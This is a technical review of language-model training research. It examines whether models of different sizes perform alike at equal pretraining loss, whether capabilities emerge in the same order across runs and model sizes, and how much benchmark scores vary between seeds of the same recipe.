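| RACE (reading comprehension) | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.975 | −0.874 |

On each benchmark, the points for the three sizes fell along one curve. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts stayed at chance in all three models until the loss fell to about 2.2, which helps explain the weaker correlations. On the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer.

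These correlations mostly reflect growth over whole runs, but they do limit how much size can matter. A linear correlation of −0.994 leaves about 1% of the variance unexplained. If TriviaQA scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, everything other than loss, including size, would account for a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. This reasoning doesn't apply to MMLU or GSM8K, because their curves bend. A more direct test would be to fit a smooth curve to each benchmark and check whether adding model size improves the predictions.

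Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, from 300M to 6B parameters, each from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These finished small models also fell largely along one curve per benchmark, but they all stayed near chance on the four hard benchmarks, so only the other eight provide much information about their profiles.

Data from LLaMA, another family of Meta models, contained one exception. During roughly the first tenth of its training, while its loss was above 1.8, the 65B model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues took these values from published graphs and suggest that smoothing of the curves may have distorted the early points. That is plausible, but the exception occurs exactly where a barely trained large model is compared with smaller models that are further through their training.

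### Equal loss with different scores

Because loss is an average, two models can reach the same value in different ways. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 on prose and 1.0 on code, while another has 1.8 and 1.2. Both have a loss of 1.5 on an equal mixture. The second model has the lower loss on a mixture with 80% prose, 1.68 compared with 1.80, but the higher loss on one with 80% code, 1.32 compared with 1.20.

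*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows that how models compare at equal loss can depend on the text used to measure the loss. It reanalyses models that another group had trained on different text collections, including C4 (web pages) and RedPajama (a broader mixture). With loss measured on C4, the C4 and RedPajama models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. With loss measured on code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models were ahead at a given loss under one of these measures and behind under the other.

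Lourie and colleagues also found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. This is a serious problem for forecasting a large model's scores from small ones, but it does not refute the idea of a shared curve, because a score that falls and then rises again could do so at the same losses in every model. Lourie and colleagues accept that models of different sizes tend to perform alike at equal loss, so their evidence mainly concerns training data and the choice of test text.

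The optimiser can also break the link between loss and scores. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a modified version, also called Nexus. In ordinary training, the optimiser combines the adjustments computed from several small batches of text and takes one step. Nexus takes a small step after each batch on a copy of the model, then passes the total change in the copy's weights to AdamW. This favours weights for which different kinds of text produce similar adjustments. All the models in the table below have 3B parameters. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last two columns are averages over eight benchmarks.

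| Training | Pretraining loss | GSM8K | GPQA | Average accuracy | Average benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 44.0 | 32.8 | 37.1 | 1.633 |
| Nexus | 1.602 | 59.0 | 29.6 | 40.3 | 1.601 |
| AdamW, twice the tokens | 1.591 | 54.0 | 23.4 | 38.0 | 1.623 |
| Nexus, twice the tokens | 1.588 | 62.0 | 20.3 | 41.7 | 1.593 |
| AdamW, cosine schedule | 1.526 | 60.0 | 26.6 | 41.0 | 1.572 |
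| Nexus, cosine schedule | 1.528 | 59.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 1.541 |

In the first pair, the losses differ by only 0.004, but Nexus is 15 points ahead on GSM8K and 3 behind on GPQA. These gaps vary with the training setup. The GSM8K lead shrinks to 8 points with twice the tokens and disappears under the cosine schedule, where Nexus moves ahead on GPQA. The gap in average benchmark loss is more consistent, with Nexus about 0.03 lower in every pair. Models with equal pretraining loss can therefore perform differently, but the exact differences across benchmarks are uncertain. Chen and colleagues also found that AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser, followed nearly the same curve of benchmark loss against pretraining loss, so changing the optimiser doesn't always have this effect.

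Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found evidence that size matters at equal loss in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models on simplified artificial text for which they knew the true probabilities, so they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. Among models close to that minimum, larger ones did better on new tasks. Within a single run, performance on new tasks also kept improving after the loss had stopped falling.

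Liu and colleagues argue that a large network could copy a small one exactly by setting its extra weights to zero. Since the large networks performed better at the same loss, training must have favoured a different solution. They found that the better models sat in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

Du and colleagues reply that large language models are still far from their lowest possible loss, and that their own tests used prompts without further training. Liu's group either fine-tuned the models on each new task or trained a simple classifier on their internal states. Both methods measure how useful a model is as a starting point for learning a new task, which could depend on size even if the model's present abilities do not. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the artificial-text experiments are weak evidence about how ordinary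 checkpoints score on benchmarks.

### Why an unfinished checkpoint differs from a finished model

The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. A typical schedule raises it during a short warm-up and lowers it later in the run. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting, which keeps the loss higher than it could be. As the rate falls, the weights settle and the loss drops. A checkpoint taken 150 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run hasn't settled in this way, unlike a model whose training was planned to stop at 150 billion. Du and colleagues therefore gave each of their 28 small models a schedule in which the learning rate reached its minimum at that model's final token.

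Comparing the models at equal loss does not remove the effect of the learning rate. Suppose a finished small model and a half-trained large one both have a loss of 2.00, but the large model's loss would fall to 1.95 if its learning rate were lowered. The large model may have learned more, but its weights are less settled. If unsettled weights damage arithmetic more than the recall of facts, the models' capability profiles will differ even if size itself has no effect.

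The Nexus experiments suggest how much the learning-rate schedule can matter. The first four models in the table were trained with a learning rate that stayed steady after warm-up and fell at the end, whereas the cosine schedule lowers it gradually. With AdamW, switching to cosine reduced the final loss by 0.080, while doubling the training tokens reduced it by 0.015.

In the same figures, doubling the tokens lowered AdamW's benchmark loss by about 0.7 for each unit drop in pretraining loss, and switching schedules lowered it by about 0.8. Switching schedules thus seems to have moved the model along roughly the same curve as adding tokens. This compares only three finished models, but it fits with Du and colleagues' finding that the unfinished checkpoints of their small models followed the same trend as the finished ones, with more scatter. The learning rate probably makes comparisons at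 equal loss noisier without invalidating them, at least for average performance.

A cleaner experiment would train the large model briefly from its checkpoint while lowering the learning rate, then match the result with a finished small model. The data mixture would have to stay the same. Some developers, including the OLMo 2 team, change it late in training, so their finished models differ from earlier checkpoints in training data as well as in how far the learning rate has decayed.

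### What average scores conceal

Xia and colleagues generated text on which small and large models would disagree. They subtracted the 30B model's next-token probabilities from the 125M model's and chose among the tokens that the small model favoured. The text was mostly grammatical but often made little sense. The 125M model's perplexity on it fell during training. The 1.3B model's fell at first and then rose, and the larger models' also rose as training continued. So models of different sizes that had the same perplexity on ordinary text gave this text different probabilities.

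The two models were expected to differ on this text because it was chosen to separate them. However, the finished models of intermediate size, which played no part in generating the text, fell in order between the two. The GPT-Neo models, from another developer, showed a similar trend with size. The disagreement is therefore systematic, even though it barely affects average benchmark scores.

Averages can also hide differences in memorisation, because two models may reproduce the same number of training passages word for word without reproducing the same ones. In a 2023 study, Stella Biderman and colleagues found that a model's earlier checkpoints forecast its memorisation better than smaller finished models did. They concluded that a run's history contains information that comparisons of finished models miss. The study didn't match models on loss, so it is indirect evidence here, but it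 suggests that which passages a model memorises depends partly on its own earlier states, and that a smaller model is an imperfect substitute for them. Checkpoints are also limited as predictors because they can't yet have memorised passages that come later in training.

A broader comparison uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is

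KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *x*. If *p* gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while *q* gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.28 bits. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode words drawn from *p* with a code designed for *q*.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* estimates the divergence between models from the probabilities they give to about 10,000 texts. The method lists each model's log-probabilities, one per text, then subtracts the model's average over the texts and each text's average over the models. The squared distance between two of the resulting lists, suitably scaled, approximates the divergence in bits per byte of text. Subtracting each model's average makes the method well suited to comparing how models'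 log-probabilities vary from text to text. If one model gave every text a log-probability ten units higher than another did, the two would end up with identical lists.

The overlap of the Pythia sizes along the leading components of this map is less informative than it looks. During the first 1,430 steps, while the learning rate is rising, neighbouring checkpoints are mostly more than 10 bits per byte apart, but the two most different finished models, 410M and 6.9B, are only 1.7 apart. The leading components therefore probably describe mostly early training, when every size starts from nearly random predictions and trains on the same text.

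The sizes separate on the lower components, which are noisier. Interpreting these components as a profile specific to each model goes beyond what the paper claims. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the separation, because neighbouring checkpoints late in training are typically just 0.011 apart. However, two 410M runs with different seeds finish about 0.11 apart, not much less than the 0.15 between the finished 1B and 1.4B models, so some of the apparent difference between sizes may come from variation between runs.

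The distances between finished models also suggest that larger models continue partly in the direction of smaller ones and partly in new directions. The divergences between successive sizes (410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B) are 0.28, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.21. Because divergence behaves like a squared distance, the total from 410M to 6.9B would be about 3.4 if every increase in size moved the model in the same direction, and 0.85 if every increase moved it at right angles to the others. The actual figure is 1.7, although a single curved path shared by all sizes could produce the same distances.

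The evidence so far is consistent with models learning in the same broad direction but differing in finer details. This shared direction is enough to make average scores rise together, both during a run and across finished models of different sizes. It is much weaker evidence about which capabilities remain related once that general improvement is removed. A more decisive test would find the point in the 6.9B model's training where it is closest to the finished 410M model. If the gap were about 0.11, the large model would at some stage have resembled the small one as closely as another run of the small model does. A much larger gap would mean that the large model never passed through the small model's final state, even if the two had the same loss at some point.

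## Whether capabilities appear in the same order in different models

The order in which models learn tasks is easier to compare than their full profiles of scores. Two models may learn at different speeds and finish at different levels, but researchers can still check whether they learned tasks in the same order, such as copying text before adding. Researchers can also rank finished models from weakest to strongest, note the first model that passes each task, and check whether the resulting order matches the order seen during training.

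Capabilities could appear in the same order across training runs but in a different order across finished models ranked from weakest to strongest. Suppose every large model learns translation early and arithmetic late, because arithmetic takes a lot of training. If translation needs a big vocabulary that only large models can store, while arithmetic fits into a tiny model, the weakest finished models could do arithmetic but not translation, the reverse of the order in which large models learn them.

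### The order of English word endings in children

Child-language researchers have studied whether children learn a small part of English grammar in the same order, and what predicts that order. Brown, in *A First Language* (1973), followed three children and recorded when each mastered 14 grammatical morphemes, which are endings and small words such as the plural *-s*, *the* and the past tense *-ed*. *Brown's 14 Grammatical Morphemes*, a Conduct Science reference sheet for speech therapists, defines mastery as using a morpheme in 90% of the places where the grammar requires it. The three children mastered the morphemes in almost the same order, and the morphemes' grammatical and semantic complexity predicted that order.

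*A cross-sectional study of the acquisition of grammatical morphemes in child speech* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 1973) compared 21 children at different stages instead of following children over time. It ranked the same morphemes by two criteria, and both rankings correlated very highly with Brown's. A morpheme's complexity predicted its place in the order, but how often parents used it did not.

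This agreement offers only limited support for comparing finished models. The 21 children were all still learning, and children typically have all 14 morphemes by about the age of four, according to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association. The children therefore resemble checkpoints from 21 runs, each at a different point in training. A small finished model, by contrast, has stopped learning and may never pass some tasks that a larger one passes.

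### Dating the arrival of a capability

To compare orders, researchers need a date for each task in each run. The emergence time is the first checkpoint at which a task score passes a stated threshold. If *x*(*i*, *j*, *t*) is again the score of run *i* on task *j* at step *t*, and *θ* is the threshold, then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = the smallest *t* for which *x*(*i*, *j*, *t*) > *θ*

If a model scores 10%, 45%, 70%, 85% and 90% at five successive checkpoints, its emergence time is the third checkpoint with a threshold of 50% and the fourth with a threshold of 80%.

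Dating a capability by the first checkpoint that crosses the threshold biases the date early, because a single lucky score fixes it regardless of later scores. On a ten-question test, a model that gets 70% of such questions right in the long run will score above 80% about 15% of the time. Some researchers therefore require the score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

Another remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the scores and find where it crosses the threshold. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) does this for OLMo 2 7B and resamples the test questions 300 times to get an interval for each crossing point. The task requires the model to copy a stem and get two features of the answer right. The model copied the stem by 11 billion training tokens (95% interval 10 to 12) and got the first feature right by 76 billion (66 to 88), so the order of these two is secure.

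The next two milestones are closer together. The model reached the 50% threshold for exact answers on combinations of features it had been shown by 224 billion tokens (143 to 293), and the 70% threshold for the second feature by 338 billion (254 to 480). This order looks odd, since an exact answer presumably needs both features. However, the intervals overlap, and the order of two tasks can also depend on the threshold the researcher chooses for each.

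### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Emmy Liu, Kaiser Sun and co-workers applied fixed thresholds to a much wider set of skills in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and working out what a pronoun refers to. Another 38 composite tasks chain simple operations. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", for example, a model has to put the verb in its *-ing* form and capitalise it. An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

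The models were OLMo 2 (1B, 7B and 13B), Olmo 3 7B, four sizes of Pythia from 410M to 12B, and two 7B models from LLM360, Amber and Crystal. Crystal was trained on much more code than Amber, which was trained mostly on ordinary text. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training.

With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs, with a range from 0.64 to 0.93. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

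*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a task's positions in the two orders and *n* is the number of tasks. For 91 tasks, a correlation of 0.81 corresponds to a typical difference of about 16 places, compared with 37 for two unrelated orders. The models therefore agree on the broad sequence and differ on many details. Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and the harder composites came late or never.

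Similarity in size seems to matter more than family. OLMo 2 1B correlates more strongly with Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72), although the same developer made both OLMo models. The lowest correlation is between Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B. Amber and Crystal correlate at 0.87 despite their very different training mixtures.

The ten models are still far from independent cases. They all learned from overlapping public text, and the four Pythia models saw their data in the same order. Shared training settings can also make a capability appear at the same point in different runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests how well Pythia models predict the second copy of a repeated random sequence. In five runs covering three sizes, this ability appears abruptly at about 2.1 billion tokens. All five runs used the same batch size and context length, which may have determined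 the timing.

### How the threshold affects the agreement

The agreement also depends on the definition of emergence. Emmy Liu's team repeated the comparison for nine of the models (36 pairs), using several definitions. Two of these set the threshold relative to the model's own best score on the task.

| Task counts as learned when the score | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
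| passes 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| passes 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| reaches 50% of the model's best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| reaches 80% of the model's best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Suppose a small model never scores better than 20% on French translation, while a large one reaches 100%. A threshold of 80% of each model's best score is then 16% for the small model and 80% for the large one. The small model may reach 16% early in training, so translation would count as one of its first capabilities even though it gets at least four out of five questions wrong.

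Relative thresholds are least reliable for tasks that a model can't do. If a model's best score on a 20-question test is one correct answer, it passes the threshold the first time it gets anything right, possibly by luck. The low correlations are therefore partly noise, and the team has good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, which mark the point where a model can do the task.

But fixed thresholds can make two models' learning orders look more similar than they are. The team puts all the tasks that a model never learns into one tied group at the end of its order. When two models fail the same tasks, this shared group of hardest tasks raises their correlation even if they learned everything else in unrelated orders. With 90 tasks, 30 of which neither model learns, the expected correlation is 0.69 when the orders of the other 60 are unrelated.

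Twelve of the 38 composite tasks ask for a reversed word, and models usually scored zero on these throughout training. If two models failed exactly these twelve, an overall correlation of 0.81 would mean a correlation of about 0.71 among the other 79 tasks. If they shared 30 failures out of 90 tasks, the same overall correlation would mean only 0.38 among the rest. Computing the correlation only over tasks that both models learned would avoid this problem and most of the trouble with relative thresholds.

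The spacing of checkpoints adds more ties. Twenty checkpoints allow only 20 dates for 91 tasks, so tasks that a model learned at different times often share a date. *From Copying to Composition* found that OLMo 2 7B could copy by 11 billion tokens, so checkpoints 20 to 50 billion tokens apart would hide the order of the earliest skills. The same model could not reliably choose the right answer for new combinations until 1,464 billion tokens, or write it out until 3,586 billion, so a study that stopped at a trillion tokens would record both abilities as never learned.

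### Predicting a learning curve from a model's internal states

Emmy Liu's team also asked whether tasks that look similar inside a model develop at similar times. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state, or for one model the output of a few components, at the end of prompts that it answered correctly. This average is the task's function vector. They measured the similarity of two tasks as

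*K* = exp(−*D*²/2*σ*²)

where *D* is the distance between the two vectors and *σ* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Next, they hid the learning curve of one composite task. A regression turned its similarities to the other tasks into a set of weights, and the predicted score at each checkpoint was the weighted sum of the other tasks' scores.

Across 26 composites, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. One of the best predictions was for translating French words into capitalised English in OLMo 2 7B, with a squared correlation of 0.99 and an average error under two percentage points.

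The average error is more informative than the correlation, because rising curves almost always correlate. The error was about 11 points when the team used all the other tasks and 24 points when they used only simple ones. In OLMo 2 13B, using only simple tasks slightly raised the squared correlation, from 0.84 to 0.86, although the error grew from 10 points to 24. Much of the accuracy probably comes from tasks very similar to the hidden one, such as the same translation in lower case.

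The method also isn't a forecast in the usual sense, because it needs the other tasks' curves from the same run, and a function vector requires a model that already gets some of the answers right. The results do support the narrower conclusion that tasks with similar internal representations tend to improve at similar times. This could be because the tasks share a component or because they are about equally hard.

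### Why a shared order does not prove dependence

If one skill requires another, the order of the two should be the same in every run. The reverse doesn't follow, because tasks can differ in difficulty without depending on each other. Suppose that emergence times follow

log *T*(*i*, *j*) = *s*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

where *s* is how slowly run *i* learns in general, *b* is the difficulty of task *j*, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to this run on this task. If the *e* terms are unrelated and have half the standard deviation of the difficulties, the log emergence times of any two runs correlate at 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80. This is almost exactly the agreement between the ten models, and in this example no skill depends on any other. A task might be difficult because its pattern is rare in the training text, because it takes several steps, or because the test is strict.

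The composite tasks allow a more specific check because the researchers built each one from known components. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either component. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases, or about 25.

The result is clearly better than chance, but some of the successes are easy. Ties count as the predicted order, and so does a composite that a model never learns, because it cannot come too early. If the reversed-word tasks make up the same share of the 76 cases as of the 38 composites, 24 of the 54 successes are automatic. Excluding those leaves 30 successes in 52 cases, still well above a third.

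Composites also tend to come later for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a model forms the *-ing* form and capitalises correctly 85% of the time each, and the two kinds of error are independent. It will get both right about 72% of the time. The composite therefore misses an 80% threshold that both components pass, even though the model may have nothing left to learn about combining them.

The exceptions are also hard to interpret. All three cases in which a composite came before both components involve naming a first letter. In the simple version of this task, the example input is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites start from a single word, so the simple version may be harder. If so, the exceptions come from the design of the test, and no model learned a composite without the skills it requires.

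Differences between runs in when they learn each capability (the *e* terms) offer a better test of whether one capability depends on another. If multi-step arithmetic depends on single-step arithmetic, a run that is unusually late in learning one should also be late in learning the other. Testing this requires many runs of the same recipe. The random seed can matter a good deal, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports capabilities that appeared with one seed but not with another.

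Research on image classifiers shows that models can share a learning order even when that order isn't necessary. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), networks that received their training pictures in random order learned them in much the same sequence. When the researchers showed the harder pictures first, the network learned those first, so the easy pictures can't have been prerequisites for the hard ones. Changing the order can still make training less efficient. In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026), Choi, Sung and colleagues reversed a 12B model's schedule of skills and lost most of the reduction in training tokens that the schedule had provided.

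### From word frequency to longer word sequences

Researchers don't need thresholds if they track what a model's predictions resemble. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with counts of word sequences (n-grams). A word's 1-gram probability is its overall frequency, while its 3-gram probability is based on how often it follows the two words before it. At each checkpoint, they correlated the model's log-probabilities for tens of thousands of words in context with the log-probabilities from n-grams of one to five words.

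The correlation between the models' predictions and word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlation with two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on. This order was the same in models from 14M to 12B parameters, on two collections of training text and in three architectures. The architectures were the transformer, which is the standard design for language models, and Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token. Michaelov and his co-authors trained 18 of the models themselves, using six seeds for each architecture and the same text in the same order across architectures. From step 80 onwards, these models' predictions at the same step correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

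They also predicted each model's log-probabilities from a combination of word frequency, 5-gram probability and a word's similarity in meaning to its context. The weight on frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on 5-grams rose. Finally, the weights levelled off. The three quantities together explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities at the peak of the frequency phase, and at least half of it at every checkpoint after the first steps.

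The order was much more consistent than the timing. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later. Since three different architectures follow the same order, the transformer design can't be the cause. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause. This seems likely, because a model that cannot yet use context can do no better than predict common words, and any particular five-word sequence is so rare that a model needs far more text to learn its statistics. The result is strong evidence that different models learn the statistics of text in the same order, but it is less informative about skills such as translation and arithmetic.

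### Eight tasks at equal frequency

Complicated tasks are often also rare in ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether complexity or rarity delays learning. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers of six sizes on equal amounts of eight artificial tasks, at three levels of difficulty. The emergence time was the first step at which accuracy reached at least 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart early in training. These are the emergence times for four of the model sizes at the middle difficulty.

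| Task | 405K parameters | 7.4M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Copy digits | 700 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Reverse digits | 700 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Odd or even number of ones | 900 | 3,700 | 600 | 900 |
| Sort numbers | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| Add | 5,700 | 3,900 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Remainder after division | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
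| Multiply | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

At this difficulty, the rank correlations between the six model sizes range from 0.93 to 1. Task frequency can't explain this agreement, because every task was equally common. But much of it comes from the gap between the five quick tasks and the three slow ones, which would give a correlation of about 0.71 even if the order within each group were random. The order within groups is less stable. Three of the six models learned remainders before multiplication and the other three did the reverse, so neither skill is a strict prerequisite for the other.

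Billa also ranked seven sets of test questions by RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a model's internal states occupy. If the states spread evenly over ten directions, RankMe is 10. The rank correlation was 1.0 between Pythia 160M and 410M and 0.964 between 160M and 2.8B. With seven items, 0.964 means that two neighbours swapped places. The ranking indicates which questions produce more varied internal states, but not when a model learned to answer them, so these correlations don't measure whether the models learned in the same order.

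### Finished models lined up from weak to strong

If loss alone determined a model's scores, every model would begin to pass a given task at the same loss, so capabilities would appear in the same order within a run as across finished models ranked by loss. Du and colleagues' results roughly fit this, since their large models stayed at chance longest on the same benchmarks that their small finished models failed.

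*Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) provides more detailed support from image classifiers, reporting that stronger architectures first learn the same pictures as weaker ones and then learn others. For language models, Billa's data contain two isolated cases of this pattern. The smallest transformer never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, while most of the larger ones took 43,000 to 56,000 steps to learn. On a logical deduction test, Pythia 2.8B scored 0% until step 10,000 and reached 50% only at the end of training, while the 410M model peaked at 28% and fell back to 4%.

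*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect the orders to match. In its simplified model, each task is made up of features, and a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength within the task. Suppose task A supplies 75% of the examples and task B 25%, and each has a main feature of strength 1 and a minor feature of strength 0.25. The utilities are 0.75 and 0.19 for A's features, and 0.25 and 0.06 for B's. A model with room for one feature keeps A's main feature. A model with room for two adds B's main feature, and one with room for three adds A's minor feature.

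Huang and colleagues expect a single model to learn features in the same order during training. They tested the theory's claims about model size on real language models by inserting new tasks into the training text of OLMo models with 4M to 4B parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

The experiments also suggest why the two orders might differ. In the simplified setting, a small model learned some of a rare task each time it appeared, then forgot it while training on common tasks. A large model kept what it had learned and built on it. An early checkpoint of a large model may therefore fail a task because it has had too little training, while a small finished model may fail because it is too small. A task that needs a lot of training but only a small model, or the reverse, would come at different places in the two orders. Computing remainders after division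 seems to be such a task, since a model with 405,000 parameters can learn it but needs 6,500 steps.

Michaelov and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. The predictions of small, fully trained Pythia models stay closer to plain word frequency than those of large ones, as would the predictions of a large model early in training. But the small models match five-word sequences almost as well as the large ones do, while an early checkpoint of a large model does not.

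The most detailed data on both orders concern individual tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a validation text and took the centre of the curve's main drop as the learning time. It did this over the training of a 1.5B model and across 60 finished models of roughly 400M to 6B parameters. During training, the model learned frequent tokens before rare ones, unlike the children, for whom frequency in parents' speech made no difference. It also learned tokens that a short context can predict before those that need a long one, and general web text before code.

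Models learned many tokens early in training and progressively fewer later. Similarly, small models learned many tokens, and progressively fewer were learned only at larger sizes. These distributions could be identical even if the tokens were learned in opposite orders, so their similarity doesn't show whether the order is the same. Correlating when each token is learned during training with the model size at which it is learned would test this directly.

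The 91 tasks would allow a similar test for capabilities. Researchers could rank the tasks by how many of the other nine finished models pass them, then compare that ranking with the tasks' emergence times in OLMo 2 13B. Many tasks would tie, because the counts can only range from zero to nine, and researchers would need to separately analyse the tasks that the 13B model never learned.

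## What repeated runs of the same recipe show

The order in which OLMo 2 13B learned its tasks comes from a single run. The recipe may determine that order, in which case other runs would repeat it, or the order may depend partly on the random seed. Training the same recipe again with new seeds can distinguish these possibilities. Such runs also share their compute, data and design. Most finished models differ in these, and those differences alone could make their scores correlate.

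### How variation divides between recipes, runs and checkpoints

Checkpoints are nested in runs and runs in recipes, much as exam sittings are nested in pupils and pupils in schools. Late in training, when growth has slowed, a checkpoint's score on a task is roughly

score = recipe average + deviation of the run + deviation of the checkpoint

If the variations between recipes, runs and checkpoints are unrelated, their variances add up. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across recipes, 0.8 across runs of one recipe and 0.6 across late checkpoints of one run. The variances are 9, 0.64 and 0.36, so 90% of the total variance lies between recipes. But when two recipes are compared using one final checkpoint each, the difference between their scores includes a chance error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging many late checkpoints of each run only lowers this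 to 1.1, because all checkpoints of a run share that run's deviation from the recipe's average. Averaging the final checkpoints of ten runs per recipe lowers it to 0.45.

Few studies have measured the lower two levels together. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1B parameters. Ten differed only in their starting weights, and the other ten only in their data order. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over a run's last checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an *R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. The last checkpoints of one run can therefore indicate which benchmarks are noisy without training more models, but they can't show whether another run would have developed differently.

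Changing either the starting weights or the data order seems to be enough to produce most of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of five 300M models in each of three conditions. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give 0.0105. With five models per condition, though, each estimate could easily be off by a third. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports substantial differences in benchmark scores between 1.3B models even with the data order fixed.

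### Fifty runs of Pythia

PolyPythias is the main public collection for studying differences between runs of the same recipe. It has ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, made up of 45 new runs and the five original ones. Van der Wal and colleagues tested some of the checkpoints from these runs on multiple-choice benchmarks, trained classifiers on the models' internal states, and tracked statistics of the weights.

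Most runs of a given size had similar accuracy curves. Accuracy rose above chance at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and the information about grammar and meaning in the models' internal states was close to its final level by about step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical phase. In one heading they attribute most of the learning to the critical phase, but in the text below it they place most of the learning before step 10,000. Accuracy also dropped at some point during the critical phase in every size except 410M.

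Similar accuracy conceals many different answers. To compare two runs question by question, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

where *p* is the share of questions on which the runs agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. On two science benchmarks, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak probably reflects shared mistakes, since the models had hardly begun to give non-random answers.

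The weights show the timing more precisely. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states according to statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. The table shows the average step at which runs entered each new state, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets. The 410M figures exclude two outlier runs.

| Size | Second state | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
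|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 (700) | 38,000 (3,500) | 72,000 (2,200) | 108,000 (2,700) |
| 31M | 7,000 (700) | 42,000 (2,600) | 69,000 (2,100) | 104,000 (2,000) |
| 70M | 6,000 (600) | 28,000 (3,100) | 58,000 (3,300) | 94,000 (2,500) |
| 160M | 2,000 (0) | 18,000 (800) | 61,000 (1,500) | 100,000 (1,600) |
| 410M | 18,000 (22,600) | 35,000 (24,100) | 73,000 (20,900) | 114,000 (4,900) |

In the four smaller sizes, the recipe clearly determines the timing. The timing varies far more among the 410M runs, even without the outliers, and van der Wal and colleagues do not explain why. Someone who studied only the smaller models would conclude that seeds hardly matter.

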